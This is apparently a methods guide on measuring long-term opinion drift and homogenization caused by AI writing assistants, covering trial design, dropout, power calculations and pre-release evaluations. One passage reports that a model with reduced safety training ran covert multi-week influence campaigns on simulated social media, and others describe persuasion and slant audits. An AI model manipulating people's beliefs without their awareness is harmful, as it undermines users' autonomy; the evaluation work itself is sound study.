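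Researchers can also randomize withdrawal to measure how much of the effect lasts after people stop using the slanted assistant. Suppose users of the neutral assistant average 50 points after 26 weeks and users of the slanted one average 52.5. The researchers then switch a random half of the slanted group to the neutral assistant. If 13 weeks later the neutral group still averages 50 and the switched group averages 52, four-fifths of the effect remains. The half that kept the slanted assistant would show how far opinions would have moved by then without the switch.

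Removing a source completely can have effects. Gauthier and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook in 2018 became less politically polarized. Taking away an assistant is therefore a different treatment from replacing a slanted version with a neutral one, and the result of one does not predict the result of the other.

Some attitudes may also take longer to change than a trial lasts. The X experiment changed opinions on current issues but not party identification or feelings towards the parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that deeper political identities may take much longer than several weeks to shift. Answers about a specific traffic charge are more likely to show the effect of an assistant's slant than answers about which party someone supports.

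X could have changed its algorithm during the experiment without telling the researchers, and the company behind a commercial assistant can do the same. If an update in week 10 removes the slant, a 26-week trial has tested only ten weeks of it. Researchers can prevent this by keeping one version fixed, or detect it by sending the same test prompts every week.

### When people do not follow their assignment

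Some participants in the X experiment went back to their preferred feed. Among those who installed a browser extension that recorded their settings, 89 percent were using the assigned feed. In the full sample, 85 percent said they had used the assigned feed most or all of the time.

Comparing only the people who kept using their assigned assistant undoes the randomization. Suppose the e-mail assistant's slanted suggestions have no effect on support for the traffic charge. In both groups, 80 percent of workers average 55 points and the other 20 percent, who dislike the charge, average 30, so each group's mean is 50. The opponents turn off the slanted suggestions, but nobody turns off the neutral ones. If everyone who turned the assistant off is dropped, the slanted group's mean rises to 55 while the neutral group's stays at 50, and the researchers would report a 5-point effect that does not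 exist.

Analysis by assigned group, also called intention-to-treat analysis, avoids this error by comparing everyone assigned to one condition with everyone assigned to the other, whatever they did afterwards. In the example, both averages are 50. The result estimates the effect of giving people the assistant when some will not use it, which is often what an employer needs to know.

It also understates the effect on people who do use the assistant. To estimate that, researchers divide the difference in outcomes by the difference in use, as in the example of an office that got the assistant early. Suppose 80 percent of the people assigned to a writing assistant use it, and 30 percent of the control group use a similar one on their phones. If the assigned groups differ by 1.25 points, the effect on people who follow their assignment is

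1.25 / (0.80 − 0.30) = 2.5 points.

This estimate applies only to compliers, the people who would use an assistant if assigned to it and would not otherwise. The 30 percent who use one without being assigned to it may be keener writers or busier workers, and the trial does not measure the effect on them. The calculation also assumes that nobody does the opposite of what they are told. In the X experiment, the estimates for people who said they had complied were very similar to those for the assigned groups.

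How much the use of outside assistants distorts a trial's results depends on the question being studied. In a trial of whether assistants make writing more alike, a control group that uses ChatGPT receives much of the treatment. But in a trial of one assistant's slant on traffic charges, people in the control group who use a neutral chatbot are not exposed to that slant. If 80 percent of the assigned group use the assistant and nobody in the control group encounters the slant, an effect of 2.5 points would appear as a difference of 2 points instead of 1.25. Researchers who survey participants about other tools should therefore also ask what they used those tools for.

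### When more people leave one group

Attrition is a more serious problem than imperfect use, because researchers can't include people in an analysis by assigned group without their final answers. Kirk and colleagues kept 1,820 of their 2,028 participants to the last day and found no difference in attrition between the versions of the AI. They paid a bonus for each completed week and let people miss one session a week, which probably helped. Almost 79 percent completed every session.

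In the X experiment, 22.7 percent of people who had to change feeds dropped out, compared with 20.9 percent of those who could keep theirs. Even a gap this small can matter when the effect is small. Suppose the same rates occurred with the slanted and the neutral e-mail assistant, so that 77.3 percent of the slanted group and 79.1 percent of the neutral group remained. About 2.3 percent of those who remained in the neutral group would then have left if they had received the slanted version, and nobody knows which people they are.

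A method called Lee bounds calculates the effect in the two most extreme cases. Researchers first remove the 2.3 percent of the neutral group with the highest scores, then put them back and remove the 2.3 percent with the lowest scores. If attitudes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 25 points, this moves the neutral group's average by about 1.4 points in either direction. An estimated effect of 2.5 points would then become a range of 1.1 to 3.9 points, before allowing for chance. In the nutrition study, which lost more of its ChatGPT group than its Google group, researchers would have to remove a third of the remaining Google users. That could move the Google group's average by more than half a standard deviation.

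Gauthier and colleagues calculated such bounds and concluded that attrition did not explain their results. The method assumes that the slanted assistant makes some people leave but makes nobody stay who would otherwise have left. Even when dropout rates are equal, the remaining groups can differ. For example, opponents of the traffic charge might leave the slanted group in annoyance while an equal number of supporters leave the neutral group out of boredom. Researchers should therefore compare the starting attitudes of those who left each group.

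The best protection against losing participants is to let them stop using the assistant without leaving the study. A worker who turns the assistant off in week 5 should still receive the final survey in week 26, and the same payment for answering it.

### When participants influence each other

In most trials, researchers assume that one person's assignment does not affect anyone else. That assumption is reasonable for strangers from an online panel, but not for colleagues who read each other's memos.

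Suppose half the workers in an office receive the slanted assistant. Using it raises a person's support for the traffic charge by 2.5 points, and reading memos that colleagues wrote with it raises everyone's support by another 0.5. If support would otherwise have been 50, users end at 53 and non-users at 50.5. The difference of 2.5 points is the effect of a person's own use, and it leaves out the 0.5 points that the assistant added for everyone.

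To capture both effects, researchers can randomize in two steps. They first randomly assign whole offices to have no users, some users or many users, and then randomly choose who gets the assistant within each office. Comparing non-users in offices with and without the assistant would give the 0.5 points, and comparing users with workers in offices without it would give the full 3 points. This design can also show whether colleagues' unassisted memos become more alike because they imitate each other. The analysis must treat offices as the randomized units, because a local event, such as a dispute about parking, could affect everyone in an office at once.

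## Choosing a design, a sample size and a length

A randomized trial gives the clearest evidence that an assistant caused a change, but it can miss slow changes if it has too few participants or runs for too few weeks. Researchers therefore have to choose the design, the number of participants and the length together. The table compares the three designs using the example of the slanted e-mail assistant and the traffic charge.

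| | Panel study | Diary study | Randomized long-term trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can conclude | Whether users' support for the charge changed more than that of similar non-users | When people see slanted suggestions, how they react, and whether their answers differ on those days | Whether the slant caused a difference in support |
| Main threat | Users and non-users might have changed differently anyway | Slow change is too small to see in a few weeks, and the diary may change the user | People leave, or don't use the assistant they received |
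| Usual length | Several months to years | Days to four weeks | Three to seven weeks in most trials so far |
| Cost and burden | Low per person: a survey and a memo every two months | High per person: one or more entries a day | High overall: software, thousands of people and months of contact |

The choice of design depends mostly on who controls the assistant. Researchers who can decide which version people receive should run a randomized trial. If a company has already given the same version to everyone who wants it, a panel may be the only option. A diary study is most useful earlier, before anyone knows, for example, how often the assistant's suggestions mention traffic.

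*Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison, but it groups diaries with chat logs and adds simulations, in which a language model plays the user. Researchers can use simulations to study harmful situations without exposing anyone to them. However, simulated users become unrealistic over long periods, so they can't replace people in a study of drift. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that each method's weaknesses are a reason to combine several.

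A 26-week trial of the e-mail assistant could combine all three designs. A random tenth of each group would keep a diary in the first and last weeks, which would show how people respond to the suggestions. Comparing these people with the rest would show whether keeping a diary changed the result. After week 26, everyone would answer a short survey every few months, as in a panel. The groups would remain comparable if similar people stayed in each.

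### How many people a trial needs

Suppose researchers want to detect the assistant's effect of 2.5 points, or 0.1 SD, by comparing a slanted and a neutral version. If they adjust for each person's attitude in week 0, they need

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² (1 − r²) / d²

people in each group, where d is the standardized effect and r is the correlation between people's first and final scores. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect. The 2 in front is there because both groups' averages contain chance error. The term 1 − r² is the share of the variation in final scores that the first scores can't predict. With r = 0.7, the result is

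n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.51 / 0.01 ≈ 800.

Because the formula squares d, an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

*Sample size estimation for randomised controlled trials with repeated assessment* (Walters, Jacques and colleagues, 2019) compares this adjustment with two simpler analyses. Researchers who ignore the first scores replace 1 − r² with 1 and need about 1,570 people per group. Those who subtract each person's first score replace it with 2 − 2r and need about 940. If r is below 0.5, subtracting the first scores is worse than ignoring them, because it adds more noise than it removes.

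An r of 0.7 may be optimistic. In 20 health trials, Walters and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.50, with lower correlations when the measurements were further apart. With r = 0.5, the trial needs about 1,180 people per group. Attitudes to a traffic charge may be more stable than patients' symptoms, but r also depends on the questionnaire. The single question in the earlier example had a reliability of 0.64, so answers from two surveys could not correlate above 0.64 even if nobody's settled attitude changed. Averaging four questions raises this limit to 0.88, so an r of 0.7 is realistic only with several questions.

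Researchers can estimate r and the standard deviation in a pilot, but estimates from a small pilot are unreliable. Walters and colleagues describe a trial of shoulder exercises whose planners first assumed a standard deviation of 24 points, which meant they needed 91 people per group. A pilot with 24 people then suggested a standard deviation of 17 and a correlation of 0.5, which reduced the requirement to 34 per group. But if scores follow a bell curve, the 95 percent interval for a standard deviation estimated from 24 people runs from about 13 to 24 points, so the first assumption may have been right. Larger datasets may give better estimates, such as the one from *Talk2AI* (2026), which followed 770 Italian adults through four waves of conversations with AI.

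When the budget sets the number of people, researchers can rearrange the formula to find the minimum detectable effect:

d = 2.8 × √(2(1 − r²) / n).

With 200 people per group and r = 0.7, this is 0.2 SD, or 5 points, twice the effect in the example. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organization, advises choosing this number based on what would matter in practice, not on what is convenient. Earlier results are also a risky guide because, as J-PAL's *Power calculations* warns, published effects tend to be larger than those a new study will find. Akbulut and colleagues planned their five-day experiment around a smallest effect of interest of 0.30 SD and aimed for 380 people per condition. A study of that size would probably miss an effect of 0.1 SD.

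### Allowing for non-use, dropout and offices

The figure of 800 applies only if everyone uses the assigned assistant and stays to the end. If assignment changes use for only 60 percent of people, the difference between the groups shrinks from 2.5 to 1.5 points, and researchers need 800 / 0.6² ≈ 2,220 people per group. If 20 percent will leave, they have to recruit 2,220 / 0.8 ≈ 2,780 per group, or about 5,560 in total. With r = 0.5 instead of 0.7, they would have to recruit about 4,080 per group.

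The required sample size grows with the inverse square of the share of people whose use changes. If assignment changed use for only 10 percent of people, the trial would need 100 times as many participants as if it changed use for everyone. David McKenzie points out in the World Bank's *Take-up and the Inverse-Square Rule for Power Calculations Revisited* that this rule is too pessimistic when the people who would be most affected are also the most likely to take part. In one example, reducing take-up from 100 to 50 percent lowered the chance of detecting an effect from 99.7 to 64.7 percent, but only to 90.4 percent when the half who took part were those the programme would affect most. The rule could be too optimistic for the e-mail assistant if the people it would influence most are the first to turn it off.

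An assumed dropout rate of 20 percent may also be too low for a six-month study. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a three-week trial with 1,400 people, 15.7 percent of those assigned to an AI did not complete all 12 sessions.

Trials that randomize whole offices need still more people, because colleagues resemble each other. For offices of m people, J-PAL multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ. This is the factor used earlier for diary entries, but ρ now measures differences between offices. With 20 workers per office and ρ = 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so each group needs 1,560 people, or 78 offices, instead of the original 800 people. Adding offices helps more than adding workers to the same offices.

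A large trial can still give imprecise results if its comparison group is very small. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), a study of AI-assisted political argument, had too few people without AI to provide a reliable baseline for changes over time. Comparing 100 people with 1,500 is about as precise as comparing two groups of 188. Unequal groups can still make sense when one condition is more expensive. If each person with the assistant costs four times as much as each person in the control group, a fixed budget gives the most precise comparison when the control group is twice as large as the assistant group.

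### Two ways an effect can build up

How long a trial should last depends on how the effect grows. Suppose first that drift is linear, so the assistant moves its users by the same amount every week and the effect doesn't fade. After four weeks, they have moved 4/26 of the 2.5 points, or 0.38 points, and detecting that takes 800 × (26/4)² ≈ 33,800 people per group.

Now suppose that each week of use adds 0.5 points and that a fifth of the accumulated effect fades before the next week's addition. Let E_w be the effect at the end of week w. The first weeks give

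E_1 = 0.5

E_2 = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9

E_3 = 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.22.

Each week's contribution shrinks to 0.8 of its size in every later week, so the total is

E_w = 0.5 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^(w−1)).

Multiplying both sides by 0.8 gives nearly the same sum, moved along by one term:

0.8 × E_w = 0.5 × (0.8 + 0.8² + … + 0.8^w).

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels everything except the first and last terms:

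0.2 × E_w = 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^w).

Dividing by 0.2 gives

E_w = 2.5 × (1 − 0.8^w).

As the weeks pass, 0.8^w approaches zero and the effect levels off at 2.5 points, because the 0.5 points gained each week then equal the fifth of the effect that fades. After four weeks, the effect is 2.5 × (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.48 points, and about 2,300 people per group are enough to detect it.

| Weeks of use | Linear drift: effect | Linear drift: people per group | With fading: effect | With fading: people per group |
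|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.38 points | 33,800 | 1.48 points | 2,300 |
| 8 | 0.77 points | 8,450 | 2.08 points | 1,150 |
| 13 | 1.25 points | 3,200 | 2.36 points | 900 |
| 26 | 2.50 points | 800 | 2.49 points | 800 |

These figures assume full use, no dropout and r = 0.7 throughout. A shorter trial may have a higher r, but this helps only a little. With r = 0.8, detecting linear drift after four weeks would still require about 23,900 people per group.

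If effects fade, a four-week trial with 2,300 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting the slant. If drift is linear, the same trial has only about an 11 percent chance. Recruiting more people to make up for a shorter trial is also expensive. At the $20 an hour that Akbulut and colleagues paid, two half-hour tests cost $20 per person. Under linear drift, participants' pay for these tests would be about $1.35 million in a four-week trial large enough to detect the slant, and $32,000 in a 26-week one. However, researchers running the longer trial would have to maintain the software and keep people involved for months.

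### How fast effects fade

The only evidence on fading comes from single conversations with chatbots. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month, which is consistent with losing about a fifth each week. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, the effect fell faster, from 0.46 SD to about 0.15 SD in one week. If two-thirds of the e-mail assistant's effect faded every week, gains of 0.5 points a week would level off at 0.75 points. Detecting that would take about 8,900 people per group, and a longer trial would not help.

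*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* had the longest follow-up, and about a seventh of the effect remained after a median of 10 months. If the effect had shrunk by a fifth every week, less than 0.01 percent would have remained. A constant rate of fading therefore does not fit this result, and part of the change seems to last much longer than the rest.

Even a small lasting part of the effect adds up when use is repeated. Suppose a seventh of each week's 0.5 points never fades and the rest fades by a fifth a week. After four weeks, the total is 1.55 points, compared with 1.48 if all of it fades at that rate, and a four-week trial could not distinguish the two. After 26 weeks, the total is 4.0 points instead of 2.5, and it is still growing.

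All of this assumes that the hundredth suggestion adds as much as the first, but people may get used to an assistant. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the advantage in engagement shrank from 11 points to 4, and detecting the smaller advantage takes about 7.6 times as many people. Researchers should therefore calculate the sample size for several patterns of change and make the study long enough for the slowest one they consider plausible.

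### When to measure, and how often

More surveys per person reduce random noise, but they help less than more people do. If researchers average m final surveys and adjust for one baseline survey, they replace 1 − r² in the formula with

(1 + (m − 1)r) / m − r².

With r = 0.7 and a constant effect, the trial needs 800 people per group with one final survey, about 560 with two and 450 with four. Even with an unlimited number of surveys, it would still need about 330. Extra surveys average out each person's daily ups and downs, but they can't remove lasting differences between people that the baseline survey missed. Only more people or better baseline measurements can reduce the error from those differences.

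Extra surveys therefore help most when answers vary a lot within each person. McKenzie (2012), in *Beyond baseline and follow-up*, recommends them for noisy outcomes such as business profits, which correlate weakly from one survey to the next. Using four final surveys instead of one reduces the required sample by 58 percent if r is 0.3 and by 39 percent if r is 0.9, according to the formula. Mood on a particular day may be similarly noisy, but an opinion on a long-debated policy probably isn't.

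When drift is slow, an early survey measures a smaller effect than a late one. If drift is linear and researchers average surveys from weeks 13 and 26, the average effect is 1.9 points, and the trial needs about 1,000 people per group instead of 800. Averaging surveys from weeks 25 and 26 lowers that number to about 590. The real gain may be smaller, because people may remember last week's answers or still be affected by the same news.

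These formulas also assume that the correlation is the same between any two surveys. In the World Bank's *Collecting more rounds of data to boost power*, McKenzie advises using the average when the correlations differ. *McKenzie Told You to Add More Survey Rounds* (Lewis, 2026) summarizes later work by Burlig, Preonas and Woerman, who found that assuming a constant correlation makes long panels too small. Researchers can instead simulate their study with the correlation they expect between each pair of surveys.

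Earlier surveys still help show how an effect grows, but this requires many participants. In week 13, the effect would be 1.25 points under linear drift and 2.36 points under the fading model. With 800 people per group, the difference between the groups has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so the survey would often fail to distinguish the two patterns.

Researchers can learn more by measuring people after they stop using the slanted assistant. Teng and colleagues did one follow-up after about two weeks and acknowledge that it can't show the whole course of the change. Researchers could switch users of the slanted assistant to neutral suggestions after week 26 and survey everyone 1, 4 and 13 weeks later. If the entire effect fades by a fifth a week, 2.0 points will remain after one week, 1.0 after four and 0.1 after 13. If instead a seventh of each week's change lasts, 2.0 points will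 remain after 13 weeks.

### Detecting a smaller spread

The calculations so far concern averages, so they can't tell researchers how many people they need to detect homogenization. For attitudes that follow a bell curve, a rough formula for comparing two groups' standard deviations is

n = 7.84 / (ln R)²,

where R is the standard deviation with the assistant divided by the standard deviation without it. If the assistant reduces the SD from 25 to 22.5, R is 0.9 and each group needs about 710 people.

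Measurement noise makes a reduction in the spread of attitudes harder to detect. In the earlier example, the standard deviation was 20 points for settled attitudes and 15 for the noise in a single answer. An assistant that draws everyone a tenth of the way towards 75 reduces the standard deviation of attitudes from 20 to 18 but leaves the noise unchanged. The standard deviation of the answers then falls only from 25 to 23.4, so the trial needs about 1,870 people per group.

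Real answers are also unlikely to follow a bell curve. On a scale from 0 to 100, many people may choose 0, 50 or 100, which changes how precisely a sample can estimate the spread. If everyone becomes more favourable, the scores of strong supporters will bunch together because nobody can answer above 100, and this can make opinions seem to converge when they haven't.

Researchers can handle these complications by simulation. In the four steps J-PAL describes, they create an artificial dataset with a known effect, run the planned test on it, repeat this at least 1,000 times and count how often the test finds the effect. For the e-mail assistant, they could randomly draw two groups from people in a pilot, using their real answers. They would move the settled attitudes of one group a tenth of the way towards 75, leave those of expected non-users unchanged, add new noise and remove some people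 to imitate dropout. If the test detects the smaller spread in 800 of 1,000 runs, the design has about 80 percent power.

The same approach works for writing. Researchers can convert memos from the pilot into embeddings and move one group's embeddings slightly closer to their average. They then apply the planned comparison, resampling by person because pairs of texts are not independent. As with the split control group, they should also check that the test finds a difference in only about 5 percent of runs when no embeddings have been moved.

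### Turning a null result into an upper bound

A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that the difference is zero. If the 26-week trial with 800 people per group estimated that the slant raised support for the charge by 0.3 points, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about −1.5 to 2.1 points. The slant may then have no effect, or an effect almost as large as the one the researchers were looking for.

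An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out any effect large enough to matter. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, stresses that researchers should choose and justify the margin for "large enough" before seeing the data. They then run two one-sided tests, one against an effect at the upper margin and one against an effect at the lower margin. Both tests succeed at the 5 percent level if the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between the margins. The interval is 90 percent rather than 95 because each test allows a 5 percent error on its own side.

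In the example, the 90 percent interval runs from about −1.2 to 1.8 points. The researchers can conclude that the effect is within a margin of 2.5 points in either direction, but the result is inconclusive for a margin of 1 point. If the true effect is zero, a trial needs about 870 people per group for an 80 percent chance of showing that the effect is within the 2.5-point margin, and about 5,460 per group for the 1-point margin.

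An effect can also be statistically significant and still too small to matter. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), a study of what language models can report about their own computation, had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough for a trivial effect to reach significance. The researchers reported the tightest margin their data supported instead of choosing one. For the e-mail trial, this margin would be 0.3 + 1.645 × 0.9 ≈ 1.8 points, or 0.07 SD. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026), which also derives margins from its data, cautions that such a margin rules out larger effects but does not establish that smaller ones are negligible.

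Reporting bounds makes it easier to see how large an effect each null result rules out. Kirk and colleagues' interval for emotional health excludes differences of more than about 0.05 SD between warm and cold chatbots. Akbulut and colleagues found no significant difference in perceived closeness between the chatbot that used an intake survey and the ordinary one, but their figures imply a 95 percent interval from about −0.25 to 0.41 SD, so a substantial effect in either direction is still possible.

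A bound applies only to the period that the study covered, and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* notes that effects below its bounds could still accumulate. Suppose a four-week trial of the e-mail assistant rules out effects above 0.5 points. If drift is linear, the effect could reach 3.25 points by week 26. If the weekly drift shrinks by a fifth each week, the limit for week 26 is about 0.85 points. Researchers who extend a bound from a short trial to a longer period should therefore state the assumption they used.

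### Fixing the outcomes in advance

Before the trial begins, researchers should preregister it by publishing a dated plan of what they will measure and how they will analyse it. For the e-mail assistant, the main outcome could be the average answer in week 26 to four questions about the traffic charge. The spread of attitudes and the similarity of the memos could be secondary outcomes. Researchers would compare people by assigned group and adjust for their answers in week 0. The plan would also include the equivalence margin, the rules for excluding people and the version of any language model used to score the memos.

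The experiment by Akbulut and colleagues shows why it matters whether an analysis was planned. In their registered test of over-reliance, they counted how many impossible suggestions people accepted from an AI and found no detectable effect of personalization. In an unplanned analysis, people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations accepted more plausible suggestions (p = 0.027). The researchers did not correct their unplanned analyses for the number of tests, so this result is better treated as an idea for another experiment than as evidence of greater reliance.

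A study with several main outcomes needs more participants. If researchers want to claim an effect whenever any of five outcomes changes, the simplest correction is to test each at the 1 percent level instead of 5 percent. This raises the required sample from 800 to about 1,190 per group.

Two other corrections are less strict. Suppose five outcomes have p-values of 0.004, 0.015, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30. The Holm method compares the smallest with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here only the first result passes, because 0.015 is above 0.0125. The Benjamini–Hochberg method compares the p-values, in order, with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, then accepts the largest one below its threshold and all smaller ones. Here that is 0.028, so the first three results pass.

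The Holm method limits the chance of even one false positive, which suits the main claims of a trial. The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false positives among the accepted results, so it suits a longer list of secondary outcomes that researchers will use to choose what to study next.

Both methods depend on which outcomes researchers group together, so the plan should define the groups. Kirk and colleagues regrouped their outcomes after registering the trial. They disclosed the change, repeated the analysis with the original groups and found the same pattern of results.

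## What an evaluator can detect before a model is released

Companies can release new versions of a model faster than researchers can finish a 26-week study of it. The AI company Anthropic announced its general-purpose model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A 26-week trial that began on the day Fable 5 came out would end on 8 December, after both newer versions were out. An evaluator who wants an answer before release has even less time, because the versions came about 12 and 10 weeks apart.

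Late results can still be useful, because companies keep older versions available for a while. According to TrustList's software directory entry *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic will not retire that version before 9 November 2027. But a trial that depends on a commercial service can lose access to it. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page includes an apology for an interruption in access to Fable 5.

### What a result for one version says about the next

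The model in a chat service follows standing instructions from the company, called a system prompt, which can matter as much as the model itself. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a safety report on Fable 5.1 and its less restricted twin Mythos 5.1, describes simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm. Fable 5.1 responded appropriately in 60 percent of them without the system prompt of Anthropic's chat service and in 94 percent with it. A company could therefore make a trial's result out of date by changing the system prompt.

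The relation between a measurable trait and its effect on people is more likely to carry over to the next version. Suppose a trial finds that the imaginary e-mail assistant shifts attitudes by 2.5 points in 26 weeks when 70 of every 100 relevant suggestions favour the traffic charge, which is 20 more than an even split. If the next version favours the charge in 60 of every 100, or 10 more than an even split, and the effect is proportional to the slant, researchers would predict a shift of 1.25 points.

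The prediction assumes that effects grow in proportion to the strength of the trait, which is a strong assumption. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, several effects peaked at a moderate strength. The new version might also remember earlier conversations, or write better suggestions that people accept more often. Researchers can check the prediction with a short trial that compares the two versions. If the new version has a much larger effect after two weeks than the old one had, the old 26-week result is a poor guide to the new version's effects.

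### Auditing the model itself

An evaluator can test a model's own slant within hours. In *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025), who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes five ways to evaluate influence, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: tests of whether a model refuses to manipulate people, conversations with simulated users, attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, monitoring of real chats, and randomized trials. Gausen says evaluators mostly use the two cheapest.

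Anthropic's test of political even-handedness uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The prompts in each pair take opposing political perspectives, and a Claude model grades whether both receive answers of comparable depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent without a system prompt, compared with 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. Most of the improvement came from requests for humorous political stories and for persuasive arguments.

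This test can reveal unequal help for people who have already chosen a side. It could miss an assistant that adds a sentence in favour of the traffic charge to a neutral memo. To find that kind of slant, an evaluator could collect unfinished memos from many people, let the assistant continue each one, and count which side the suggestions favour. An 80 percent chance of distinguishing a 55–45 split from an even one requires about

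7.84 × 0.25 / 0.05² ≈ 780

memos. Supporters and opponents of the charge should both rate a sample of the suggestions, because a model used as a grader may share the slant. They should also judge how strong the arguments are. An assistant could favour each side equally often and still give one side all the good arguments.

An evaluator can use the same memos to test whether the assistant makes texts more alike, by comparing how similar its continuations are to one another with how similar human-written continuations are. Sending the same prompt a thousand times would exaggerate the problem, since real users start from different drafts. Even a careful audit measures only what the assistant offers, which users may then edit. In Jo and Raghavan's story-writing experiment, people with a reason to be original removed most of the excess similarity before they submitted their work.

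An audit also doesn't measure how users respond to the model. Gausen points out that influence depends on the user, the context and the length of the interaction. A model's slant might be clear and change nobody's opinion, or be barely measurable and change many opinions a little.

### Simulated users

A language model can play the user, so an evaluator can run 130 simulated working days in an afternoon. The results are useful for measuring drift only if the simulated users change their minds as real users would.

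Simulated users behave differently from people even in simple tasks. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks in which a user needs an AI agent's help. The simulators were too cooperative, varied too little in writing style and showed little realistic frustration. Agents therefore succeeded more often with simulators than with people, and the simulators rated the agents more favourably than people did.

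A simulated office worker who is too cooperative would accept suggestions that a real one would resist, which could exaggerate drift. If simulated workers all write alike from the start, they have little variety to lose, so an evaluator might miss homogenization.

*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) criticizes simulations in which users cannot give up their goal, since real workers can turn off an assistant that annoys them. Allowing simulated users to leave may not be enough to make them realistic. In a Google project with 4,146 real shopping conversations, one simulated shopper was instructed to quit if it became too annoyed, but it was still not fully realistic.

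Results about persuasion can also depend on which simulator researchers use. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared an ordinary language model with a simulator built on a Bayesian network, which represents a person's beliefs as linked probabilities. The ordinary model responded too strongly to a naive persuader, scoring +0.076 compared with −0.069 for the network. The choice of simulator also changed how leading AI models ranked as persuaders. The network seemed more human, scoring 81.3 against 64.7, but a language model awarded those scores, and a simulator that seems human can still have simulated beliefs that change at the wrong rate.

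Anthropic's upper threshold for harmful manipulation, Tier 2, includes the ability to manipulate beliefs over the long term without the target's awareness. Evaluators asked a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training to run multi-week influence campaigns on simulated social media. It scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in the two scenarios, both in the Tier 2 range. Anthropic still called the result inconclusive, partly because the scores were near the maximum and partly because simulated targets cannot show whether a real person's change in belief would last. The fully trained models refused the tasks.

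Simulated users are more useful for studying the model than for studying people. A long simulation could show whether the e-mail assistant's suggestions become more slanted as it learns a user's preferences. Before using a simulator to predict changes in opinion, researchers should check whether it reproduces the known results of a real trial. If it can't reproduce how the engagement advantage shrank in the month-long trial by Kirk and colleagues, researchers have little reason to trust its six-month forecast.

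### One session with real people

A one-session experiment takes days and can show whether a slant affects people at all. In the running example, a single session might shift attitudes by 3 points on a survey taken right afterwards. With r = 0.7, about 560 people per group would be enough to detect that shift. Recruitment need not be an obstacle, since the AI Security Institute's persuasion research involved 77,000 people, according to Gausen.

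Testing whether the shift lasts requires a much larger study. If a fifth of it remains after a week, the difference is 0.6 points, and researchers need about 13,900 people per group, 25 times as many. A follow-up with the original 560 per group would probably miss it.

One-session experiments are well suited to comparing versions of an assistant. If the new version shifts opinions by 6 points in a session and the old one by 3, the company has a reason to investigate before release. But two versions with equal effects in the first session can differ in later ones, for example because one stores information about what persuaded the user last time.

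### Two to four weeks with an unassisted test

When versions are released 10 to 12 weeks apart, a trial can last about four weeks at most, because researchers also need time to recruit participants and analyze the results. Participants use either the new version or a neutral one every working day, and take the unassisted test before they start and the day after their last session.

Companies may still be training the model during a four-week trial, so the trial may have to start with an earlier snapshot. Anthropic's card distinguishes snapshots from different points in training and reports most results for the final one. Evaluators should therefore repeat the audit of slant and sameness on the final model.

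With 1,000 people per group, r = 0.7 and full use of the assigned assistant, the minimum detectable effect is

d = 2.8 × √(2 × 0.51 / 1,000) ≈ 0.09 SD,

or 2.2 points on the traffic-charge scale. If assignment changes use for only 60 percent of people and a fifth leave, the limit rises to about 4.2 points.

The table shows the chance that the trial with full use and no dropout would detect several patterns of change. In the two patterns with fading, each week of use adds 0.5 points.

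| Pattern | Effect after 4 weeks | Effect after 26 weeks | Chance of a significant result in week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear drift | 0.38 points | 2.5 points | 8% |
| A fifth of the effect fades each week | 1.48 points | 2.5 points | 46% |
| Two-thirds of the effect fades each week | 0.74 points | 0.75 points | 15% |
| No effect until week 9, then linear drift | 0 points | 2.5 points | 5% (false alarms) |

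The trial would probably miss every effect in the table. After four weeks, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting linear drift only if the drift were fast enough to reach 14.5 points by week 26, which would be a very large change in public opinion.

Slow homogenization is just as hard to detect. If answers follow a bell curve, the smallest fall in the standard deviation that the same trial can detect is from 25 to about 22.9 points. If the assistant steadily drew people a tenth of the way towards one position over 26 weeks, the standard deviation would have fallen only to 24.6 after four weeks.

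A trial of this length is better at finding changes that happen quickly and last at least a few weeks. Unlike a single session, it can also reveal an early benefit that fades. Shortening it to two weeks would halve any linear drift that builds up during the trial.

### Predicting later effects from early ones

If a company can't wait 26 weeks, it might measure something earlier that predicts the final result. Statisticians call such a measure a surrogate outcome. Researchers first need an older study that followed people for the full period. From it they calculate h(s), the average attitude in week 26 among people whose early measure was s. In the new trial they collect only the early measure S and estimate the long-term effect as

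average h(S) with the new version − average h(S) with the comparison version.

S can combine several measures, such as unassisted attitudes, trust in the assistant and the share of suggestions a person accepts.

The calculation works only if the early measures capture every way the assigned version affects the final outcome, so two people with the same early measures must have the same expected attitude in week 26, whichever version they use. The relation between early and late measures must also be the same in the new study as in the old one.

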